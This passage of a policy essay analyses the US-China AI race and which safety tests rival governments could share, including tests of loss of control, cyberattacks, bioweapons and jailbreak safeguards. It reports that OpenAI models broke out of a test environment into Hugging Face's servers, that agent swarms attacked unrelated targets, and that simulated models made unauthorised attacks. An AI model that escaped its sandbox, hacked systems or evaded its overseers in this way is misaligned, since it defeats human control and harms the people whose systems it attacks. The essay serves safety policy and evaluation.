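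Statements from people in the companies support the same conclusion. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, "a very plain idea". The writer jacquesthibs, who collected these remarks, has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. A DeepSeek engineer, Liu Shengyu, explained in a blog post that he keeps working on systems he expects to outdo him because other companies' models would develop even if he slacked off, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race". In the same post, translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), Liu adds that he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He is only one engineer, but his reasoning follows Thompson's four steps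 from the Chinese side.

The two approaches have also begun to mix. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September that the United States needs more open-source models to counter China's, while Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed. Companies in both countries want capable models and many users, but they differ in which of the two they can get more easily.

### How many months apart the models are

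Analysts measure the gap in months by taking a Chinese model's score, finding the first American model that did as well, and counting the time between the two releases. UK AISI used this kind of comparison to reach its figure of four to seven months for hacking. Epoch AI, an American research group, combined many benchmarks into a single index and in January 2026 put the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range from four to fourteen. The two ranges overlap, although UK AISI's covers only hacking and Epoch AI's covers general ability over three years.

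Rankings can make the gap look much smaller. Zhou reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 fourth among 189 models, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 came first on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Yet Kimi K3 trailed the best American models by a wide margin in UK AISI's simulated attack. These results do not contradict each other, because they concern different models and skills. A rank also does not show how far a model is behind those above it, and developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks more easily than to a long attack on an unfamiliar network.

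Yu goes further, saying that leading Chinese companies can often match or overtake a rival's key technologies within one or two model cycles, and that by CAICT's count the cycle for top models has shrunk from months to weeks since 2024. Together, these claims would put China only weeks behind. UK AISI's tests and Epoch's index both show a wider gap. Yu may have meant individual techniques, which are easier to copy than a whole model's performance.

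All these estimates depend on release dates, and developers do not release models as soon as they have them. If an American company held its model for *a* months before release and a Chinese company held its own for *c* months, then

true lag = measured lag + *a* − *c*

If the American company waited four months before releasing its model and the Chinese company waited one, a measured lag of six months is actually nine. If the waiting times were reversed, the actual lag is three months. Neither waiting time is public.

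Both sides hold models back. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one not yet released, had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material from the test. *Who Will Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026) compares them to a candidate who climbs out of the exam hall to search the teacher's drawers. Foreign analysts learned about the stronger model only because of this incident. Alibaba's closed version shows that even a Chinese company famous for open models may keep its best work closed.

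The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. Amodei believes that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because AI now helps to build its successors. If he is right, a six-month lag is a larger difference in capability now than it was in 2024. The United States also accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, partly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. To the extent that this happens, China's progress depends on America's, and China would probably slow down somewhat if the United States did, even without an agreement.

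### The missile gap

The missile scare that Emery-Xu and colleagues mention shows how wrong an estimate of a rival can be. In February 1960 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies, forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on the "missile gap". In September 1961, after the first successful spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the agencies cut their estimate of its current force to between 10 and 25 launchers, when it actually had four.

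The analysts overestimated because they had little evidence of what Soviet factories were producing and reasoned instead from what the factories could produce. Kennedy's government kept expanding the missile force after the estimate was corrected, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, which had been behind the whole time, went on to build well over 1,000 missiles of its own. Military budgets depend on more than intelligence estimates, so no one can say how many of those missiles the error produced. But the forecast, which was too high by a factor of at least 35, helped create political support for the build-up.

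An American official who infers a secret Chinese superintelligence project from the talent of Chinese engineers would be repeating the analysts' mistake. In other respects the comparison is poor. Satellites can count missile sites, but a model is a file that someone can copy or hide. But anyone can download Kimi K3 and test it, whereas the Soviet Union never gave the Americans a missile to examine. In 1960 many Americans thought they were behind, while Trump says that the United States leads, so an error today could just as well make Washington complacent. A correct estimate of China's progress would remove one reason for American speed, but the commercial reasons would remain, because people pay to use AI models every day.

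### Whether talk of a race creates one

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, with only financial and physical limits on either. Amodei also accepts that there is a rivalry. He wants to slow China's progress and argues that if democracies don't build AI, authoritarian powers could build it instead. Those who want an American lead to protect other countries also expect it to leave time for precautions. But a lead makes people safer only if the leader uses that time for precautions, and competition between American companies pushes them to build the next model instead.

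In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the danger of a race from the danger of talking as if there were one. Such talk can make governments insecure and discourage them from cooperating, even if nobody has started to race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China was making an all-out national effort to reach superintelligence first. In his view, American leaders risk provoking the race they describe.

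*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critique of American policy in The Cairo Review, traces this process through actual decisions. American officials came to believe that the first country to reach human-level AI would gain a decisive advantage, so from October 2022 they restricted China's access to advanced chips. China then worked hard to build its own supply chain, centred on Huawei, and officials in Beijing learned that Washington expected the winner to take everything. The article calls the arms race a "self-fulfilling prophecy". It also quotes Amodei's own warning in 2017 that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

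The sequence is plausible, but it leaves out China's earlier ambition. In 2017, five years before those controls, the State Council had already set the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. American talk and policy therefore did not create this ambition, but they may have changed the motive for it, from a wish to prosper through AI to a fear of depending on a hostile supplier. Liu's distrust of Anthropic fits that explanation, as does the reaction of the state-run *Global Times*, which called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook".

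Some people in China also reject the race. In an interview with People's Daily (2026), the AI researcher Zeng Yi said that humanity must keep AI development from turning into an arms race. He thinks one country might create the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everyone would require international cooperation. He would rather slow down a little and lay firm foundations. Zeng does not set policy, but the interview's publication in the Communist Party's main newspaper suggests that caution is a respectable position in China.

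China's published targets count users and devices, which supports the view that it is running a different race from the United States. Its leading laboratories, however, are plainly trying to match the American frontier. The evidence fits a broad contest for markets, influence and technological independence better than a race between the two governments to build superintelligence. This weakens the claim that any American delay would hand Beijing a decisive victory. But a Chinese company can still reach a dangerous capability while its government focuses on factory automation.

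In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, asked 3,128 American adults to choose between rules for AI and faster development. Some 80% chose to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Only 9% chose to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules, although American leaders often speak of the race as if the public demanded it. In the same survey, about four in five thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many people evidently want both the lead and the rules. However, neither question mentioned China, and the first did not mention falling behind a rival. Fewer people might choose the rules if they were told that keeping them would put the United States in second place.

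### Whether anyone is racing to safety

Anthropic has the best-known theory of how competition could make AI safer. The company tried to show that a developer can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that companies would compete on safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". It can work only if the people who might reward the safer company can tell which company is safer.

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that this was no longer enough, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. Among other measures, he proposed slower progress across the industry and outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic immediately and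 unilaterally committed to the evaluators, while most of the slowing would depend on others. This division fits Martin's prisoner's dilemma, since a company can compete on openness to inspection without losing much ground but risks falling behind if it delays its next model. Amodei still supports the race to the top and presents the new plan as a way to encourage it.

Chinese developers started from a low base. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, of which only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. She then lists what leading Chinese companies did in the weeks before her column of 1 December:

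| Company | Recent step |
|---|---|
| Tencent | Published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including outside evaluations of frontier risks |
| DeepSeek | Hired a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control |
| Moonshot | Reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Zhipu | Reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages |
| Alibaba | Added safeguards to its flagship and kept the stronger version closed |

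Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include outside evaluations of that kind. Moonshot's step is the strongest evidence because the company gave up some capability, and hacking ability overlaps with the programming skill that customers pay for. Alibaba's is the weakest, since a company can also keep a model closed to charge for it.

None of this yet proves that the companies are competing on safety. Chinese officials have announced legislation for the whole life cycle of AI systems, and five companies that expect the same law would be likely to improve their safety practices at the same time. Competition would be evident if customers began to choose models for their safety record, or if one company's disclosures forced rivals to match them. Tencent's report could start such competition, but after only a few weeks it is too early to tell.

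The other kind of race to safety, in which researchers try to keep up with the technology, is easier to find. A Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic ingredients of a loss of control are already present and measurable. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has said that keeping recursive self-improvement safe for all countries will require international cooperation. Governments meanwhile use safety failures against each other. Zhong Yan's commentary on *Qiushi*'s website treats the Hugging Face incident as evidence that the United States pays too little attention to safety. The obvious reply is to ask how Chinese models behave in the same test.

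## Choosing what to test together

In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent described a new US-China dialogue on what Washington calls "superintelligence". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". These tests could cover anything from how often a chatbot invents facts to whether it can help design a pathogen. A government can safely share some of them with a rival, but others would teach the rival how to do the dangerous task being tested.

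### Four conditions

A subject suits joint testing if it meets four conditions:

1. Both sides would suffer from the harm.
2. The test reveals little about how to cause the harm.
3. The testing method does not itself make models more capable.
4. The testers can state the result without giving away secret detail.

Harm from terrorists and criminals meets the first condition most easily, and American and Chinese experts have already written about it together in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. Political content does not meet it, because the two countries disagree about what counts as misuse. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that few Americans would call it misuse to make a model break that rule.

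For the second condition, Guest and Williams separate two kinds of dangerous ability. Offensive abilities, such as knowing how to build a biological weapon, are useful against an enemy. Evasive abilities help a model escape human oversight, such as by copying itself to a server that its developer does not control. They consider tests of evasive abilities safer to share because it is hard to see how a rival would use those abilities against another country.

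The third condition concerns elicitation, the methods testers use to draw out a model's abilities. Testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some of their products. A good test can also help someone who wants a model to have a dangerous ability, because it shows whether each new version is getting closer to it.

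Delegations can reveal secrets without mentioning a score. Some testing advice matters only for models above a certain level of capability, so a country that offers it implies that it has such a model. If one delegation keeps raising biological weapons, the other may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the first country's laboratories have seen something new.

A pass-or-fail result reveals less than a score, but only if the two sides fix the pass mark beforehand. Suppose a test has whole-number scores from 0 to 100. A rival that can choose a new pass mark after each result can work out the exact score from seven results, because seven pass-or-fail results can distinguish 128 possibilities. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar problem in aerial surveillance by allowing only certified sensors with a resolution set in advance.

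### Evaluations compared with other joint research

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, compares the risks of working together on verification, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Joint work in any of these areas could advance AI capabilities everywhere or help a rival catch up. It could also expose secrets about other strategic technology or give the rival a chance to commit sabotage.

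Verification is a good candidate for joint work because it mostly confirms what a developer already knows. For example, a method for proving how much computing power a training run used does not improve the model. Inspectors might still learn about a data centre's chips and security systems, and a dishonest partner might plant a weakness in a verification tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in the open and paying people to find flaws in them.

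Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, also carry little risk, since they contain knowledge that both sides already have. The main danger is political, because governments and companies often try to shape international standards to suit themselves. Shared infrastructure is riskier because a partner could misuse or tamper with a computing cluster, though sharing general testing software, such as UK AISI's Inspect, probably reveals little.

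Bucknall and colleagues judge that evaluations and infrastructure are harder to cooperate on than verification or protocols. They do not advise against cooperating on evaluations, and their ranking leaves out benefits, which they did not set out to compare. Two governments could safely agree on what counts as an incident and still not know whether either country's models can attack a power grid. Verification cannot replace evaluation, because someone must design and run a test before anyone can verify that a developer reported the score honestly.

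The risk varies more within evaluations than the ranking suggests. Bucknall and colleagues themselves regard tests for false or biased content as much less sensitive than tests of cyberattack capabilities. They also see little danger in joint research on why test scores mislead, for example when the test questions were in a model's training data. The risk therefore depends more on the subject of the work than on the fact that it is an evaluation.

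### Five candidate subjects

Two countries can share a test in three degrees. They can hand over the questions themselves. They can share only the method, meaning how to build, run and score the test, and each write their own questions. Or they can tell each other only whether a model passed. The four conditions point to different choices for different subjects:

| Subject | What each side gains | What could leak | What to share |
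|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Warning that a model could help terrorists start an outbreak | Which steps are hardest and how to get past them | Pass or fail |
| Cyberattack ability | Warning of attacks by criminals, and time to strengthen defences | Unpublished software flaws, attack tools, relative strength | Pass or fail |
| Loss of human control | Evidence of whether either side's models evade oversight | Techniques for building more independent agents | The method |
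| Strength of safeguards | Evidence of how hard it is to make a model help a criminal | Prompts that defeat the safeguards | The method |
| Reliability in ordinary use | Fewer failures in software and infrastructure | Very little | The questions |

Biological weapons meet the first condition as well as any subject could, but a good set of test questions with an answer key would contain part of the instructions for making such a weapon. The two sides could share only their verdicts, which avoids this problem but leaves each unable to judge the other's test. As a partial remedy, both could run their secret tests on the same open-weight model and compare verdicts. If the verdicts differed, they would know that at least one test needed work.

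Loss of control is a better subject for close cooperation. An agent that escapes may attack anyone, and help may come from either country. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026) notes that an open Chinese model from Zhipu reportedly helped contain the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face. Xiao is deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which has run talks with American experts since 2019.

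The line between evasive and offensive abilities has blurred since Guest and Williams drew it in 2024. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the models escaped by hacking. Even in 2024, the two researchers warned that testing whether a model can copy itself and survive on its own might help people build better agents. Testers can limit the problem by recording what a model tries to do but not how well it does it. UK AISI's simulations of GPT-6 Astra show this is possible, because testers could count unauthorised attacks without giving the model a real target.

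In safeguard testing, the sensitive material is the successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The two sides could agree on how many hours the attackers get, which kinds of attack they try and what counts as success, and send the jailbreaks only to the developer whose model was tested. They would also have to agree on what a model should refuse. A filter that blocks questions about nerve gas can also be used to block questions about a political protest, so an American tester would have reason to limit the agreed refusals to weapons and hacking.

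Open-weight models complicate any comparison of safeguards, because users can retrain them to stop refusing harmful requests. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call the security of such models an unsolved technical problem that would benefit from joint work. But they warn the US against using the talks to push China away from open models, since the Chinese government would see this as an attempt to hold back its companies.

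Reliability is the easiest subject. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that China already has a state-led project to build a safety benchmark covering data leaks and hallucinations, in which a model presents invented facts as true. MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to cover hallucinations, faulty code and bad recommendations where these could cause catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. Reliability does not fully meet the third condition, because a model that makes fewer mistakes is a better product, but companies on both sides already work on reliability for commercial reasons.

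MacCarthy and Schonander list three risks: cyberattack, help with weapons and reliability failures. They mention control only as a way to reduce risk, through techniques that keep models inside safe environments. The omission of loss of control from the list is surprising, because it is the only grave danger in the table for which rivals could comfortably share the method.

### Why cyber tests are both urgent and hard to share

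Models can already carry out serious cyberattacks, and the ability is spreading. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of official talks on AI risk to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model to the public. The company set up Project Glasswing to help others defend their systems against such attacks, and the project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. It included no Chinese institutions, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. TC260, China's most influential AI standards body, also warns in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale.

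A hacking test needs a target with a flaw the model can exploit. If the testers use an unpublished flaw, anyone who sees the test can use it in a real attack. If they use published flaws, as UK AISI and CAISI did with V8, the model's training data may have included them, and a high score is then weaker evidence of how the model would handle new ones. A realistic test of an attack on a power grid would require details of a real grid's defences, which few governments would show to a rival. The software that lets a model run commands and retry failed steps during a test would be just as useful to an attacker.

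Governments also want this ability for themselves. The United States and China could both use a model that breaks into foreign networks, though neither has much use for one that escapes its operators. Test results would therefore interest military planners. Guest and Williams give the example of a country that reveals its superiority in AI-based cyber defence. Its rivals might respond by investing in more sophisticated attacks or by finding ways to compete that do not involve computers.

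A workable compromise would be to build an imitation network for an invented company and report only whether a model completed the attack unaided. The Last Ones, the simple range in the Kimi K3 assessment, could serve at first. But the leading models progressed from that range to Zero Energy in eight months, so such tests go out of date quickly. Once every leading model passes the shared test, it no longer distinguishes them, and each harder replacement has to look more like a real network.

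Xiao suggests that the two governments agree on categories of critical infrastructure to protect and on a voluntary "negative list" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Testers could choose their targets from those categories and build, for example, a fictional hospital without using the plans of a real one.

### One word for safety and security

English speakers usually distinguish safety, which concerns accidents, from security, which concerns deliberate attacks. Chinese uses *anquan* for both. The word appears twice on the title page of Framework 3.0, and the official English version translates it as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. English usage is not entirely stable either, since UK AISI changed the "Safety" in its name to "Security" in 2025.

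*Anquan* can also refer to political security. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) found that Chinese standards written in the name of AI safety fit the Communist Party's system of information control. The standards require developers to red-team a model by asking it difficult questions to check that its answers are "safe". An American who hears that a Chinese model has passed red-teaming may assume that it refuses to help with weapons, but the testers may have cared more about forbidden political topics.

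The official lists of risks differ as well. China's Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, covered nearly thirty risks, including job losses, malicious versions of open models and terrorists learning about weapons. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) expected political content to remain the top concern because it had driven China's binding AI rules until then. Version 2.0 also discussed loss of control and proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, although Thorbecke describes this risk as an addition in version 3.0. Version 3.0 goes further by warning that AI has begun to improve itself and may develop beyond what people can foresee.

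According to Xiao's summary, the American government's June 2026 orders on AI security cover mainly cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, military uses and malicious use, and leave out political content. They focus more on attackers than on models that escape control, although CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that the wider American debate was about whether frontier AI could threaten humanity. It also found that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. The American and Chinese lists overlap most clearly on cyberattack, which is also the subject with the most secrets to protect.

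### What the experts did about the terms

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua CISS have tried to reduce such misunderstandings through their unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Each team wrote its own definitions of the terms, rather than agreeing on a common set, so that the other could see what it meant.

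The work began with military terms. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) opens with the definition of a weapon. In Munich in February 2025, the teams turned to the risks of AI itself. They proposed 20 terms, and each team then defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The Chinese team's next instalment, in December 2025, covered only the term "loss of control".

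That instalment, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), found no established definition of loss of control in Chinese writing on AI and proposed one. Under its definition, an AI system is out of control if it does not pursue the objectives humans intended, or if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which the American team has since extended, uses the term only when humans cannot direct or oversee the system. Astra's unauthorised attacks in UK AISI's simulations would probably count as loss of control under the Chinese definition, because nobody had intended them, but probably not under the American one, because the testers could have stopped the simulation at any time.

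The Chinese document also applies "loss of control" to knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Americans would normally call it misuse if a terrorist got a weapon recipe from a model that was working as its operator intended. Two teams that had agreed to test for loss of control could therefore spend months on different work, with one asking a chatbot about nerve agents and the other checking whether an AI agent tries to copy itself.

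The American glossary defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that permanently harms at least 20% of a nation's people or makes at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. This would be a poor threshold for a biological test because it would exclude a pandemic that permanently harmed 10% of the population.

Neither glossary is official policy, and by March 2025 there were only nine pairs of definitions for the 20 proposed terms. But the comparison suggests that testers could save time by describing a behaviour instead of labelling it. For example, "The model copied its weights to a server that the testers had not authorised" means much the same in both languages.

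### Whether only harmless subjects will qualify

A sceptic could object that the four conditions defeat their own purpose. Rivals can learn more from a test when the ability is more dangerous, so cautious ones will end up comparing low-risk problems, such as how often their chatbots invent facts. Some Chinese proposals do favour low-risk subjects. Xiao thinks that child protection and employment may be the easiest subjects for the two governments, and the November essay in *Qiushi* favoured starting with climate warnings and disaster relief.

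Nuclear weapons are a counterexample, because two rivals found something they could share even on such a dangerous subject. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides plainly benefited and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked.

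Loss of control is a similar opportunity for joint testing in AI, because a test can show that a model tries to escape without showing anyone how to build a weapon. The sceptic is mostly right about cyberattacks. The two countries will probably share little more than whether a model passed a test on a simulated network, and by the time one passes, criminals may already have something as good.

Harmless subjects can still help the two sides get used to working together. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) found that earlier contact had helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate on the locks, while a lack of it hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances favoured sharing. A few months of joint work on hallucinations could supply some of that contact. But both governments might then stop there and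 present the results as proof that they are dealing with AI safety. They could guard against this by setting a date at the outset for the first test of loss of control.

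## Choosing who tests whose models, and where

The US and Chinese governments can share with each other only the test results they have, so choosing a testing arrangement starts with what each government can already find out about its own companies' models.

### What each government can see at home

The US government's access to models depends on the developers' agreement. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days from 2 June 2026 to create a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also defends secret government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.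 The order expressly creates no licence requirement.

The government went further on 12 June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and it waited until July for clearance to launch the model broadly. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a blog post from the Foundation for American Innovation, had made the same argument in June.

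The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models on 3 August but withheld the document, the metrics and the starting date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Chinese officials therefore cannot tell what passing the American test means, and American officials could not explain a classified test to them even if they wanted to.

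A later agreement may be easier to build on. On 30 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a commitment that includes independent audits, and private auditors could discuss their methods with foreigners far more freely than the NSA can. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

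Chinese law requires a developer that offers an AI service to the public to complete a "dual filing" with the regulator. The developer must disclose its technical documentation, its arrangements for human oversight and content moderation, and its assessments of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide. The safety assessments required since 2023 deal mainly with political content, but the technical standards are getting broader. TC260's priorities for 2026 include the safety of AI agents, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI, but it contains no new legal requirements, according to the same newsletter.

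Of the 857 Chinese releases that analysts reviewed, only nine had a published safety result at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Companies may have run tests privately, so this figure measures disclosure and is weak evidence of how much they test.

Neither country requires a company to show the government a model it keeps for its own use. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased at the time. Even if the two governments pooled everything their current rules entitle them to see, they could still miss the most capable model in either country.

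### Seven arrangements

The options below are ordered roughly from least to most ambitious. The United States and China have tried only the first, so the last column's entries for the others are forecasts.

| Arrangement | Who holds the model | Who runs the test | Who sees the result | What governments must do | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert exchange | Its developer | Nobody, since the experts only compare methods | Nobody abroad | Send qualified people regularly | Talk takes the place of testing |
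| AI safety in parallel | Its developer | Each country, in its own way | Each country, unless it decides to share | Act at home and explain what they do | Neither side does anything costly |
| Parallel testing | Its developer | Each country, by an agreed method | Both, in full or as pass or fail | Agree on the method and the pass mark | One side tests a weaker model or misreports |
| Joint red-teaming | A university or similar host | A mixed team | The team and the developer | Permit the research and the travel | The team gets only older or weaker models |
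| Mutual testing | Its developer | Testers from the other country | Both | Authorise foreign access | Secrets leak, or one side withdraws |
| Neutral host | Its developer or the host | The host's staff | Both | Accept the host and leave it alone | The loser rejects the result |
| Joint laboratory | Both countries | The laboratory's staff | Both | Merge companies and share computers | A secret national project overtakes it |

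### Talking without bargaining

MacCarthy and Schonander want government specialists from both countries to meet often and exchange testing protocols, without either side making its conduct depend on the other's. They also want each side to promise to contact the other between meetings if something urgent happens. As a precedent, they cite Presidents Biden and Xi both affirming in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated when and how to announce this, but each held to the policy for its own reasons.

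Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" applies the same principle to what governments do at home. He expects each government to make its most important decisions alone, out of self-interest, and thinks the talks could improve those decisions. The United States could share its longer experience of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. China has four years of experience registering and testing models without dramatically slowing its industry. If the technical details were too risky to discuss, the experts could keep to general approaches. Sheehan would end the talks if China offered safety work only in exchange for chips.

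An official at such a meeting can claim to take a risk seriously without doing so, but Sheehan replies that a long conversation usually makes it clear whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. Someone who has tested a model for dangerous biological capabilities can explain which early versions of the test failed and why, and someone who is bluffing will struggle to. But this shows only that a government employs competent people, and it may still ignore them.

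In the worked game's prisoner's dilemma, two states that each follow their own interest both go fast, and safety in parallel cannot hold either of them to a delay that goes against its interest. Sheehan accepts that his approach may be insufficient, and he regards binding agreements as a bonus. This modest approach makes more sense for testing than for a pause, because a test takes a developer days or weeks and a government has its own reasons to want the result.

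Parallel testing would go one step further by giving both countries the same method. Some Chinese experts are interested. AI Safety in China reported that in March 2026 Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for work on mutual international recognition of evaluation results. Each country would still have to trust the other to be honest about its own models, but they could check whether they apply the method in the same way by running it on the same open-weight model and comparing scores.

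### What the scientists asked for

Scientists have gone further than their governments in saying what a test should establish. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought leading Chinese and Western researchers together five times since October 2023, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines for AI systems: copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, helping develop weapons of mass destruction, carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own, and deceiving their makers or regulators about any of this.

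The Beijing signatories asked for more red-teaming and for automated evaluations with human oversight. They said developers should have to demonstrate convincingly that their models would not cross the lines. In Venice that September, participants asked governments to require developers to present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before deploying a model above a set level of capability. They also wanted research into how states could verify safety claims made by developers and perhaps by other states.

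Models have since moved close to at least one of the lines. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on the Zero Energy range, but it is debatable whether this crosses the line on cyberattacks, because the range had no active defenders and no real victim. The signatories did not say who would settle such a question. The developer is a poor judge because it carries the burden of proof and would be ruling on its own evidence.

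The Singapore Consensus of 2025 is a research agenda that came out of a conference hosted by Singapore's government, and it has 88 signatories from 11 countries. It treats risk assessment as one of three main fields, alongside building trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. It calls for better tests but does not ask governments to open their models to each other.

These dialogues have had a visible effect in China. Andrew Yao, one of the main conveners of IDAIS, and Xue Lan, who signed two of its statements, went on to help build China's own network of safety institutions. But the participants may have agreed with one another because they were already worried. China Focus also acknowledges that in the United States the researchers in these dialogues and the people who brief Congress work largely apart, and that Western participants cannot always tell whether a Chinese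 colleague is giving an independent opinion or the state's.

### The International Network and why China is outside it

Governments have a separate network for their testing institutes. It began at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 with a statement of intent to cooperate on safety science. The statement set no specific goals but listed things the institutes "may" do together, such as exchanging or jointly developing evaluations, as CSIS' *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) explains. Germany and Italy signed but did not become initial members, and Kenya filled the remaining place. Two US cabinet members announced the final list.

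The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was its first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It had the same ten members in July 2026.

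Members have run joint testing exercises, and in July 2026 they completed their first guidance on good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice for independent testers on choosing benchmarks, making tests comparable, bringing out a model's abilities and keeping proper logs. In a companion article, the Canadian institute recommends disclosing a test's purpose and method but withholding hazardous datasets and details of successful jailbreaks. The guidance is public, so a Chinese laboratory could follow it without becoming a member, which may be the easiest way to start parallel testing.

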